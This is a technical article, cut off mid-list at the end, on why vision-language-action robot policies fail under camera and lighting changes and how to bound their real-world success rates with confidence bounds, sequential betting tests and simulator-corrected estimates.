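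In the bracket cell, suppose the upper camera hangs one metre above the tray and somebody tilts it by 5 degrees. A bracket directly below now appears where a bracket almost 9 centimetres away used to appear (1 m × tan 5°). A policy with a fixed translation from image position to arm position would reach that far to the side. The gripper shifts in the image too, so a policy that steers by the gap between gripper and bracket could still reach the bracket.

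A policy can also use the background as a shortcut for working out where the camera is. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (*Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, 2025) built six simulated tasks, each with a fixed and a randomised scene, to separate the background from the camera position. Policies that did not receive the camera's position often inferred it from the static background, which stopped working when the workspace or the camera moved. A new wall panel could therefore have some of the same effect as a bumped camera. Jiang and colleagues then gave the policies each pixel's line of sight, computed from the known camera position, which helped ACT, a diffusion policy and SmolVLA generalise significantly better to new viewpoints.

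*An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026) questions whether a policy needs to know the camera's position, and hypothesizes that it needs to know where the things in the image are relative to the robot. The researchers built a policy on a network designed to recover geometry from several views. With randomly placed cameras, this policy outperformed the alternatives and performed nearly as well as policies with a fixed camera.

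A more direct test of the geometric explanation is to undo the camera's movement in the data. *ATK* (2025) describes a policy that works from tracked points on objects. After moving the camera to three new angles, the researchers calculated where those points would have appeared to the original camera. When they gave these positions to the unchanged policy, the robot succeeded again. The evidence is a video demonstration without success rates, and the correction requires the exact positions of both cameras.

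Tu and colleagues trained a policy to estimate, alongside its actions, where the gripper and the relevant objects are relative to the camera. In use, the policy still receives only ordinary images. With the outside camera in unseen positions, this training raised average success in simulation from 37.4% to 78.4%. The gains were smaller when the objects, scene or lens changed. This is the pattern to expect if missing geometry caused most of the camera failures. On four real tasks, the policy's success rate was 68.1%, compared with 3.1% for ordinary behaviour cloning from one fixed view.

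The way a policy represents movements may also matter. Most VLAs use fixed world coordinates, so the numbers for "approach the handle" change with the handle's direction. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the policy first chooses a local coordinate frame, composes the movement there and rotates the result back. On LIBERO-Plus, this policy scored 69.7% under camera changes, against 59.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. However, it also gained about 12 points under lighting changes, which don't alter the scene's geometry, so the local frame may not explain all of the improvement. The OpenVLA-OFT figures match an earlier edition of the results by Fei and colleagues, so the two policies may not have been tested on the same variants.

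### Small errors over many steps

Each movement of the arm affects the next image. If the gripper drifts a centimetre off the demonstrated path, the wrist camera's view is slightly unfamiliar, and the next prediction may be worse. A classical result in imitation learning bounds this effect. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a rollout, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability of an error per step in the states the demonstrator visits.

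In the worst case, the first error takes the robot into a state unlike any in the demonstrations, and it errs at every step from then on. A first error can occur at any of $T$ steps, with an average probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and it adds a cost of at most $T$. The expected total cost $J$ of the policy $\pi$ therefore exceeds that of the demonstrator $\pi_E$ by at most $T^2\varepsilon$:

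$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon$$

For a policy that always returned to the demonstrated path right after an error, the extra cost would grow only with $T\varepsilon$.

Suppose picking and placing a bracket takes 300 steps. If the policy has a 0.01% chance per step of leaving familiar states, it completes 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97%, of its rollouts without leaving them. If new lamps raise the chance to 0.5%, the share falls to 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. An engineer who compared actions one step at a time would find nothing wrong in 99.5% of steps and might well approve the lamps. The bound is uninformative in the second case, because $T^2\varepsilon$ is 450, which exceeds 300, the maximum possible for a 300-step rollout.

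The calculation treats the steps as independent, but new lamps affect every step, so errors may cluster in the scenes the policy handles poorly. Some departures also do no harm because the policy recovers. A policy that issues 30 movement steps at a time makes only ten decisions per rollout, which gives it fewer chances to err, but the arm then runs longer without correction.

### Masks instead of pixels

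If policies fail because they depend on appearance, a policy that learns less about appearance should keep more of its success after a change. Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mask World Model*. Their model first learns to forecast masks, which mark the pixels belonging to the arm and to each relevant object and leave out texture and light. An action network then uses the model's internal features. Software drew the masks for training, but the deployed policy receives only camera images.

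The researchers compared it with GE-ACT, which forecasts full images, and with π0. All three policies received 50 demonstrations for each of four real-world tasks: packing bread and a hotdog into a basket, putting a pen in a drawer, pouring water, and shelving a book. Each policy then attempted every task 20 times under each condition. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is the average success rate over the three changes divided by the nominal rate.

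| Policy | Nominal | New tablecloth | Dimmer or brighter light | New object colour | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-ACT | 23.8 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 15.0 | 0.53 |
| π0 | 38.8 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 26.3 | 0.49 |
| Mask World Model | 67.5 | 27.5 | 56.3 | 42.5 | 0.62 |

The mask policy succeeds most often in every column, but it was already far ahead under nominal conditions. The difference in retained success is much less certain, because GE-ACT's nominal rate rests on 19 successes in 80 rollouts, so the gap between 0.53 and 0.62 could be chance. Almost all of that gap comes from the tablecloth condition. Under new lighting the mask policy kept 83% of its nominal success and GE-ACT kept 79%, and under new object colours both kept 63%. These results give some support to the idea that pixel forecasts tie a policy to its background, but very little to the idea that the mask policy has a particular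 advantage under new lighting.

Lou and colleagues also argue that errors caused by appearance compound over a rollout. In one pair of models tested in simulation, replacing pixel forecasts with mask forecasts raised success by 9 to 13 percentage points on LIBERO's three shorter suites and by almost 22 on the suite with long tasks, as expected if errors compound. There was no such gain in a second pair, which passes internal features rather than finished forecasts to the action network. Its published success rates average 91.9% with pixels and 91.8% with masks, and the mask version is three points worse on the long tasks.

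### Live and frozen images

Feedback from the cameras normally lets a policy correct its errors. After a visual change, the same feedback may mislead it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested this by withholding new images from five policies during some rollouts. Just before the change, the simulator froze the picture and kept supplying it for one eighth of the prediction steps that an undisturbed run needs. The researchers define the feedback gain as

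$$G=(S_{1,\text{live}}-S_{1,\text{frozen}})-(S_{0,\text{live}}-S_{0,\text{frozen}})$$

where $S_1$ is the success rate with the change and $S_0$ the rate without it. A negative gain means that live images help less after the change than in an undisturbed run, though they may still help. The table gives success rates in percent and gains in percentage points. Anchor-Align is a policy designed for robustness.

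| Policy | No change, live / frozen | Camera moves, live / frozen | Gain, camera | Gain, lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 / 48.1 | 38.3 / 21.3 | −31.9 | −2.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 / 85.6 | 16.3 / 38.8 | −30.2 | −1.9 |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3 / 74.4 | 12.1 / 19.4 | −24.2 | +0.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 / 91.9 | 16.6 / 30.6 | −19.9 | −1.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 / 91.9 | 75.8 / 85.6 | −15.4 | −0.6 |

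When the camera moved, four of the five policies did better with an outdated image than with a current one. A fixed translation from pixels to arm positions would produce this result, because the old image still matches the translation. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, did better with live images even after the move, and its gain is negative only because freezing the image hurts its performance so much in an undisturbed run. After a brief lighting change, live images remained about as useful as before for all five policies.

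However, freezing the images seems to do more than remove information. When an obstacle appeared in the arm's path, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9.0% of rollouts with live images and 50.0% with frozen ones, even though the frozen image could not show the obstacle. The freeze may have changed the timing or route of the arm's movement.

In a related experiment, the researchers paused the arm after the change. Pausing raised π0.5's success rate under camera motion from 16.3% to 93.1%. The rate was also 93.1% after camera dropouts, lighting changes and several other disturbances, which suggests that the disturbances had ended by the time the arm resumed. Pausing might therefore help the bracket cell with a passing shadow, but not with new lamps.

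Looking at the scene more often did not reliably help either. The researchers varied how much of each predicted movement the policies executed before taking a new image. Averaged over five kinds of runtime change, such as a moved target or a blocked path, the success rate was 21.6% when the policies executed the whole movement, 24.1% when they executed half and 19.2% when they executed an eighth.

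### Does training on shifted scenes cure the problem?

The obvious remedy is to train on the changed scenes. Fei and colleagues trained a copy of OpenVLA-OFT, called OpenVLA-OFT+, on shifted scenes using more than 20,000 successful trajectories. On LIBERO-Plus, it scored almost 12 points higher than a variant tuned jointly on the four original suites without the altered scenes, and 37 points higher under camera changes.

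Almost none of this improvement carried over to another benchmark. Under the static shifts of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, OpenVLA-OFT+ averages 59.2% and the jointly tuned variant 59.3%, because gains and losses cancel out. Averaged over the four suites, the extra training raised success under altered scene appearance from 87.9% to 93.7% and under occlusion from 73.7% to 80.9%. It lowered success by about four points under camera-pose changes and by about six under changes such as field of view and cropping. Success under camera-pose changes probably fell because the altered training scenes moved only the outside camera.

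*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also trained π0.5 on its own shifts, with ten trajectories for each of eight tasks, and tested it on other tasks. Average success over five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of that gain came from obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Under camera changes it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, so training with moved cameras on some tasks helped little on others.

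Training works better when it targets the cause of a failure. Tu and colleagues got their large gains by adding geometric information to the training, and Xing and colleagues report that carefully chosen changes to existing data reduced π0's shortcuts in simulation and on a real robot. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) points out that even datasets recorded with several calibrated cameras usually cover few viewpoints. Some groups therefore generate images from additional viewpoints.

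For the bracket cell, the recommendations of Xing and colleagues mean that the operator should film both grey and blue trays under both sets of lamps, and vary the bracket positions across the whole tray for each pairing of tray colour and lamps. If the operator films the blue trays only under the new lamps, tray colour and lighting become linked in the recordings, and both can become linked to where the brackets lay that day. If a camera might get knocked, the operator should also record demonstrations with that camera displaced.

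## How much can be concluded from a few dozen trials?

Suppose the owner of the bracket cell retrains the policy on the new demonstrations, switches on the new lamps and watches the arm seat 20 brackets in a row. A policy that fails to seat one bracket in ten would still do this about 12% of the time. At 95% confidence, the 20 successes show only that the success rate is at least 86%. The reliability of that figure depends heavily on how the owner ran the trials.

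### A lower bound on the success rate

Let $p$ be the unknown success rate and $k$ the number of successes in $n$ rollouts. The standard lower bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the value $\underline{p}$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,\underline{p}^{\,j}(1-\underline{p})^{n-j}=\alpha$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ or more successes if the success rate were $\underline{p}$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the bound is therefore the success rate at which a result this good or better would occur in 5% of evaluations. The bound can exceed the true $p$ only if $k$ is so high that the policy would reach or beat it less than 5% of the time. Such results together have a probability below 5%, so the bound holds in at least 95% of evaluations. The 95% describes the method over many evaluations, not the probability that one particular policy is good enough.

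Software computes the bound as a quantile of the beta distribution. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *CORE-RL* to bound the failure probability of policies whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. They avoid the textbook normal approximation because it is unreliable for probabilities near 0 or 1. After 20 successes in 20 trials, that approximation gives a margin of error of zero, as if the policy could never fail.

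The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly more cautious than it has to be. Success counts are whole numbers, so the actual error rate usually lies somewhat below 5%. Vincent and colleagues use up the remainder by drawing a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and solving

$$P(X>k)+(1-U)\,P(X=k)=\alpha$$

where $X$ is the number of successes in $n$ rollouts at success rate $\underline{p}$. With $U=0$ this is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and any other draw gives a higher one. The confidence is then exactly 95%, and no other bound with that confidence underestimates the true rate by less on average.

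Because the randomized bound depends on a random draw, $U$, two evaluators with identical results can report different bounds. Clopper–Pearson requires 59 faultless trials to support a success rate of 95%, but an evaluator who draws $U=0.5$ needs only 45. The evaluator must draw $U$ only once and record it, because redrawing until the bound looked good would void the guarantee. For a factory's acceptance test, the Clopper–Pearson bound may be worth the extra trials.

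### Recoloured objects and a second red cup

A lower bound of zero on the success rate is always valid but useless, so Vincent and colleagues measure a bound's tightness as well as its confidence. They define tightness as the average amount by which the bound falls short of the true success rate, calculated at the true rate where that average is largest. For 50 rollouts at 95% confidence it is 0.118, so on average the bound lies at most about 12 percentage points below the true rate. An evaluator can choose any two of confidence, tightness and number of rollouts, and those determine the third.

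Vincent and colleagues checked the method on five simulated tasks, each with its own diffusion policy, after changing colours in the scene. Performance clearly fell when a can was made lime green and the floor beige, and when a square part was made tan in another task. A blue cube in a lifting task, a whiter wall in a tool-hanging task and new colours in a two-armed transport task did little harm. They could not say why recolouring the object mattered in some tasks but not in others, which is a good reason to test the effect of such changes.

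The researchers used 1,000 simulated rollouts per task to estimate the true success rate accurately. They then computed 100 separate bounds per task, each from 40 further rollouts. Depending on the task, 90% to 97% of the bounds held. With only 100 bounds per task, chance could explain the lowest share. The raw success rates from 40 rollouts were too high about half the time, as expected from an unbiased estimate.

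One real-robot test used a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. The training scenes had no other objects on the table. The policy succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 with objects of other colours. The 95% lower bounds on the success rate are 0.035 and 0.641. Clopper–Pearson gives 0.028 and 0.640 for the same counts, so the random draw made little practical difference. A user who needs a success rate of 60% could accept the policy for tables without red clutter.

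A low lower bound on the success rate can come from a bad policy or from too few trials. To reject the policy for tables with a second red object, the user therefore needs an upper bound. For 4 successes in 50 trials, the 95% upper bound is about 17%, far below the required 60%.

The same approach works for measurements such as cycle time. Vincent and colleagues bound the entire distribution at once, so the user can choose any time limit after the trials. Suppose 48 of 50 cycles in the bracket cell take less than 12 seconds. A simple bound of this kind, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$, or about 17 percentage points, from the observed share. With 95% confidence, at least 78% of all cycles then take less than 12 seconds. Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter bound.

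### Fifty-nine faultless brackets

If every rollout succeeds, $k=n$ and only one term of the Clopper–Pearson sum remains. The bound is then

$$\underline{p}^{\,n}=\alpha,\qquad \underline{p}=\alpha^{1/n},\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln p^{*}}$$

where $p^{*}$ is the success rate the owner wants to demonstrate. The table gives the number of faultless trials for 95% confidence. Its last two columns, explained below, apply to a test of twelve lighting conditions.

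| Success rate to support | One condition | Each of twelve conditions | Twelve conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 53 | 636 |
| 95% | 59 | 107 | 1,284 |
| 99% | 299 | 546 | 6,552 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 5,478 | 65,736 |

Each additional nine in the required success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of trials by about ten. GS and colleagues stress that the confidence level and the required reliability are separate choices. The confidence level controls the risk of being misled by a small sample, while the required reliability depends on the failure rate the user can accept. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds comparatively few trials, since supporting a 95% success rate then takes 90 faultless trials instead of 59.

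Requiring a faultless run can also reject a good policy. A policy whose true success rate is 99% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 rollouts without a failure. The owner can instead plan a longer test, with 93 trials if one failure is allowed or 124 if two are. The owner must choose among these plans before the first rollout.

Errors in judging the rollouts also matter. If a person wrongly records 2% of successes as failures, a perfect policy would pass the 59-trial test only 30% of the time. Recording 2% of failures as successes has little effect, because there are few failures to misjudge. The switch in the fixture helps avoid these errors if it registers only properly seated brackets.

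None of these numbers can show that a protective stop is reliable enough, for which industrial standards use failure rates per hour.

### When the sun sets during the test

The binomial formula holds only if the rollouts are independent and identically distributed, which means that no outcome affects another and every rollout draws its conditions from the same fixed distribution.

Sunset can change the conditions midway through a test. Suppose the bracket cell gets daylight, and the policy seats 98% of brackets by day but only 70% after dark. If the owner runs 30 rollouts in the afternoon and 30 in the evening, a typical result is 50 successes in 60, with a lower bound of 73%. That bound is higher than the true success rate for the night shift and far below the rate for the day shift. The owner could test each shift separately or spread the rollouts at random over the working day. Spreading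 them gives a bound on average performance over the day, so it can still hide a bad night shift.

Rollouts can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. A dropped bracket may stay in the tray and block the next one. If the worker fills the tray once and the arm empties it, the bracket positions in successive rollouts are related, so 59 rollouts provide less information than they would if the brackets were freshly arranged each time.

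Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down, before any testing, how many rollouts there will be and how the tester will choose the starting conditions.

### Twelve lighting conditions

Suppose the hall has twelve lighting conditions, such as three lamp settings at each of four times of day, and the owner computes a bound for each condition from 59 faultless rollouts. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too high. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too high can reach $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

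A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the bounds. If each of the twelve is wrong with a probability of at most $0.05/12$, the probability that any of them is wrong cannot exceed the sum, 0.05. This holds whether or not the conditions are related. The requirement becomes

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05/12)}{\ln 0.95}\approx 106.9$$

or 107 faultless rollouts per condition. The correction itself is moderate, since it less than doubles the number of trials per condition. Most of the cost comes from testing twelve conditions at all. At half a minute per rollout, the 1,284 rollouts would keep the arm busy for almost eleven hours, which is feasible in the bracket cell but hardly for a task that a person has to reset by hand.

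The requirement that no rollout fail is a bigger obstacle. A policy with a true success rate of 99% in every condition would complete all 1,284 rollouts without a failure only about once in 400,000 attempts. A policy with a 99.9% success rate would still pass only 28% of the time. A realistic plan would allow a few failures per condition and run more trials.

Picking one of the twelve conditions at random for each rollout takes fewer rollouts. Then 59 faultless rollouts support an average success rate of 95% over the twelve, but the rate in one condition could still be as low as 40% if the other eleven were perfect. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the cell can stop under the bad lamp setting.

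GS and colleagues map a policy's reliability over a grid of conditions, in their case different levels of sensor and actuator noise. Their formula sets the confidence for each grid point separately, so anyone relying on the whole map would have to correct for the number of points.

### Why stopping at a good moment invalidates the bound

Suppose the owner plans 59 trials and one of them fails. The table of test plans shows that one failure is acceptable in 93 trials, so the owner runs 34 more. If all 34 succeed, the owner reports 92 successes in 93 trials and a lower bound of 95% on the success rate. If another one fails, the owner extends the test to 124 trials, where two failures are acceptable.

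Each of the three plans is valid if the owner commits to it in advance, but not if the owner chooses between them after seeing the results. For a policy whose true success rate is exactly 95%, the first plan gives a bound above 95% in 4.8% of evaluations. Extending to 93 trials after a failure adds another 2.6 percentage points, and extending to 124 adds 1.8. The total chance of a bound that is too high is 9.3%, almost double the stated 5%, and it grows with further extensions.

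This is a form of p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, point out that it can happen without intent to deceive. An evaluator who adds trials after an inconclusive first batch invalidates an ordinary test. When the researchers repeated a standard test for comparing two success rates after every trial, it exceeded its permitted false positive rate.

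Yet it is sensible to look at the results early. If the robot drops the first five brackets, evaluators should be able to stop without running the other 54 trials. Sequential tests allow this by accounting for every look in advance. Some set a maximum number of trials and divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Others need no maximum and treat the evaluation as a series of bets.

### Betting against a low success rate

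Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe the basic construction. To show that the success rate is above some value $\mu$, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on success before each rollout. If $y_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the wealth after rollout $t$ is

$$M_t(\mu)=M_{t-1}(\mu)\,\bigl[1+\lambda_t\,(y_t-\mu)\bigr],\qquad M_0(\mu)=1$$

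The stake $\lambda_t$ may depend on earlier results but not on the next one. If the true success rate $p$ is at most $\mu$, a positive stake cannot make money on average, because the expected gain in each round is $\lambda_t(p-\mu)$ times the current wealth. The gambler can therefore get rich only by luck or because $p$ is greater than $\mu$.

Luck has a limit, which Ville's inequality states:

$$\Pr\left(\sup_{t\ge1} M_t(\mu)\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\le\alpha$$

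For $\alpha=0.05$ the threshold is 20. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average final wealth is still at most 1, because the game is fair or unfavourable. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than one in twenty, that average would exceed 1. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every rollout, and the total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

For $\mu=0.95$ in the bracket cell, the largest possible stake is $\lambda=1/0.95$. At that stake, each success multiplies the wealth by $1/0.95$, or about 1.053, so the wealth passes 20 after 59 successes in a row, the same number the fixed test needs. But a single failure reduces the wealth to zero permanently.

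With half that stake, a success multiplies the wealth by 1.026 and a failure halves it. A run without failures then takes 116 rollouts, and each failure takes about 27 additional successes to offset. The owner can keep testing after a failure without starting over or breaking the guarantee. The best stake is larger for a nearly perfect policy than for one that fails occasionally. Most methods adjust the stake as results come in, and Chen and Weng use simulators to help choose it.

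Betting against every possible value of $\mu$ at once turns the test into a running interval, called a confidence sequence. After each rollout, the interval contains the values against which the gambler's wealth has never reached 20. With probability at least 95%, it contains the true success rate throughout the evaluation. The interval can be wider than one from a test with a fixed number of trials, because it has to hold whenever the evaluator stops. As in other tests, the rollouts still have to be independent and identically distributed, which may not be true if the evaluation runs past sunset and the lighting changes.

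### Is one policy better than another?

Evaluators often need to know whether a retrained policy beats the old one, or whether the same policy does worse under new lighting. Vincent and colleagues used published results to make this kind of comparison between RT-2, an early VLA, and a policy called VC-1 in three settings. For each setting, they computed a lower bound on RT-2's performance and an upper bound on VC-1's, each at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together at 95%. RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound in all three. The method also shows how well each policy performs, but a direct test can often detect a difference even when these bounds do not separate the policies.

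Snyder, Hancock and colleagues built a direct sequential test called STEP. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP divides the permitted error equally among those trials. Before the first rollout, a program computes which pairs of success counts would justify stopping at each stage. The table shows their comparisons on real robots. Where STEP reached a decision, the number of trials it needed depended slightly on the maximum, which they varied between 50 and 500.

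| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per side | Trials STEP needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, longer or shorter training | 92% / 56% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning a spill, familiar or changed towel and mug | 80% / 28% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Carrot on plate, OpenVLA or Octo | 76% / 68% | 100 | no decision |
| Carrot on plate, fewer or more distracting objects | 68% / 59% | 100 | no decision |

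The second row compares one policy across two sets of scenes that differ only in their objects. The familiar scenes had a white towel and a short blue mug, and the changed ones had a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. The new mug's height may require a different movement, so the change in appearance may not explain the whole drop in performance. The evaluators tested each of ten starting arrangements five times, so the evidence is strongest for those arrangements.

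The carrot results matter more for anyone who expects a small effect. After 100 trials per side, there was still not enough evidence to tell whether a gap of eight or nine percentage points was real. Snyder and colleagues calculate that, if the true rates matched the observed ones, reliably detecting the difference could take up to 500 trials per side. An undecided test does not show that the policies are equally good. The same caution applies to Cowling's comparison of normal and dim light.

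Partial credit can reduce the number of trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, apply the betting idea to scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks a policy completed. Their test, N-SCORE, multiplies the wealth after each pair of rollouts by

$$1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and the old policy and $\xi$ is the stake. They reanalysed five tasks from Toyota Research Institute's study of large behaviour models, which had used 500 hardware rollouts for these comparisons. STEP would have needed 376 with success or failure as the result, and N-SCORE 286 with partial credit. An older betting method needed even fewer, 260, so on this hardware data the saving came from the finer scores rather than from the new test.

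Partial credit also changes what the test measures. A policy that grips every bracket but seats none would get credit for gripping, yet it is worthless to the owner. The finer score helps a developer choose between two versions, but the acceptance test should still count seated brackets.

Comparing many policies is harder because even seven policies form 21 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction leaves each pair a very small share of the permitted error. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) passes a pair's share to the pairs that are still open once that pair is settled. It also uses these shares to choose which policies to test next. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than a sequential Bonferroni correction.

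AnyRank was applied to RoboArena, a benchmark in which many laboratories compare policies on their own robots. RoboArena's leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise preferences into a complete ranking however little data there is. Its ranking of seven policies changed as more data came in. After 5,106 evaluations, AnyRank placed five policies above the other two but could not separate those five, whose average scores ranged only from 0.40 to 0.46. A buyer choosing among VLAs can therefore conclude little from a difference of one or two places on such a leaderboard.

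### Toyota Research Institute's blind trials

N-SCORE reanalysed data from an unusually careful evaluation, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) and published in *Science Robotics* in 2026. The institute's LBM team used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations to train large behaviour models, which are policies trained on many tasks at once. The team compared these models with policies trained from scratch on a single task, in 1,800 real rollouts and many more simulated ones.

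The evaluator ran the real trials in bundles. For each bundle, the evaluator arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image. Every policy then attempted the task once, in random order, and the evaluator reset the scene to the same arrangement between attempts. The evaluator did not know which policy was running. Each policy attempted each task 50 times under each condition.

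Bundles help keep the comparison fair when the light fades over an afternoon. All policies are tested under similar light, and the random order prevents one of them from always going last. But the success rates still don't measure performance under one fixed lighting condition.

A second group of people checked the records of about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original judgement of success in 2.3% of cases. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing a policy that succeeds in 80% of rollouts with one that succeeds in 50%, but it would matter a great deal in a test meant to support a success rate of 99%.

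Pooled over tasks, the large models fine-tuned for the task being tested beat the single-task policies, both under nominal conditions and after changes to the scene. In simulation, they were significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under nominal conditions and on 10 of 16 after the changes. On real robots, they were significantly better on 2 of 3 tasks under nominal conditions and on 2 of 5 after the changes. The evidence that broad training makes a policy more robust is therefore much stronger in simulation, where each task had up to 200 rollouts per policy and condition, than on real robots, where each had 50. The team did not correct for the number of tasks, so a few of the individual results could be false positives.

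The success rates are weak evidence of how the policies would perform in other workplaces, because the team aimed for tasks that policies would complete about half the time, where differences are easiest to see. It also tested only one trained copy of each policy, so its reported uncertainty leaves out the effect of retraining from a different random start. The owner of the bracket cell faces the same limit and has to repeat the acceptance test whenever the policy is retrained.

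## Can simulators and edited images replace trials on the real robot?

Showing a 95% success rate under each of twelve lighting conditions takes at least 1,284 rollouts, and the owner has to repeat the test after every retraining. A simulator could run that many attempts overnight. But simulated steel brackets reflect light and slip differently from real ones, so simulated results need to be compared with real trials before they can support a claim about the real robot. In the bracket cell, the data for that comparison would come from trials under the old lamps, and it may no longer be valid under the new ones.

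### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure a simulator's average error on a few real trials and subtract it. Their method, SureSim, draws test conditions at random from one distribution, for example different bracket positions in the tray. The robot and the simulator both attempt $n$ of these conditions, and the simulator alone attempts $N$ more. If $Y_i$ is the robot's result in condition $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, the simplest version of the estimate is

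$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the simulated success rate, and the second corrects it. If the simulated rate is too high on average, the correction removes the excess. The estimate is therefore right on average, however poor the simulator is.

Suppose the simulated success rate in the bracket cell is 0.80 and the mean paired difference is −0.12. The estimate is then 0.68, but its precision depends on how much the differences vary from pair to pair. The table shows two sets of 100 pairs that both give this estimate. The intervals are rough normal approximations and assume enough extra simulations to make the 0.80 practically exact.

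| Pairs | Both succeed | Only simulator succeeds | Only robot succeeds | Both fail | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 68 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Unrelated results | 54 | 26 | 14 | 6 | 0.56 to 0.80 |

The unrelated simulator's results are about what chance would produce if a simulated attempt gave no information about the real attempt from the same starting position. The 100 real rollouts alone would give an interval of 0.59 to 0.77. The closely matched simulator narrows that interval, while the unrelated one widens it.

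The general condition follows from the variance of the differences:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)=\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\,\sigma_f$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results and $\rho$ is their correlation. Simulation can help only if this variance is smaller than $\sigma_Y^2$. When real and simulated results vary equally, $\rho$ must exceed 0.5.

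Badithela and colleagues compute the interval with a betting method, related to confidence sequences, that is valid for small samples. They tested SureSim on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photo. They tested a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate on the other objects, and a version of π0 trained on seven objects on putting things into a box. A grasp earned partial credit. Each test used 60 pairs, and the intervals had 90% confidence.

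| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

These savings are modest, and more simulation would not increase them much. In the π0 test with four starting positions, the interval had almost stopped narrowing after 500 extra simulations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. The last row, which leaves out the difficult position, may matter most for a factory. π0's average real score there was 0.98, so the simulator had hardly any variation to predict. A policy good enough for the bracket cell would probably show similarly little variation.

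The extra simulations also have to come from the same distribution as the real trials. Badithela and colleagues didn't have a large set of objects available both physically and in simulation, so they took the additional ones from a public library. In the π0 test with four positions, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects, possibly because the library objects were harder. This makes the corrected estimate about 0.78, lower than the robot's average score of 0.825 on the paired objects.

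### When the lamps change after the pairing

Suppose the owner collected all the pairs under the old lamps and then changes the lamps in the simulator. The simulated success rate drops from 0.80 to 0.78, and applying the old correction of −0.12 gives 0.66. But if the new lamps cause glare on the steel that the simulator does not render, the real rate could be 0.45. The right correction would then be −0.33, and no number of pairs collected under the old lamps could reveal that. The interval around 0.66 could be very narrow and still miss the true rate.

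The guarantee still holds here, because it covers only the distribution from which the owner drew the pairs. If the owner picked the lamps at random for each pair, the data would include both sets of lamps, but the bound would apply only to average success over the two. To get a bound for the new lamps alone, the owner needs pairs recorded under them.

An experiment by Badithela and colleagues suggests that a change of light can sometimes leave the results almost unchanged. They ran π0 in two versions of the simulator with different lighting and treated one version as the real world. The average scores were 0.751 and 0.731, with a correlation of 0.97. But both versions used the same renderer, so neither could show a reflection that the renderer leaves out. For the tests on the real arm, they had also adjusted the simulated lights to make the policy perform as well as possible in simulation.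 Repeating this adjustment for new lamps changes the simulator, so the old pairs of real and simulated trials no longer measure its error.

### Using simulators to set the stakes

The method of Chen and Weng avoids this problem by never adding simulated results to real ones. It builds on the betting test for success rates, in which a gambler's wealth grows as evidence against a candidate rate $\mu$ accumulates. Simulators only help to decide how much to bet:

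1. Before the test, the owner obtains a predicted mean and variance of the results from each simulator in a collection. All simulators start with equal trust.
2. Before each real rollout, a program averages the predictions, weighted by trust, into a mean $m_t$ and a variance $v_t$.
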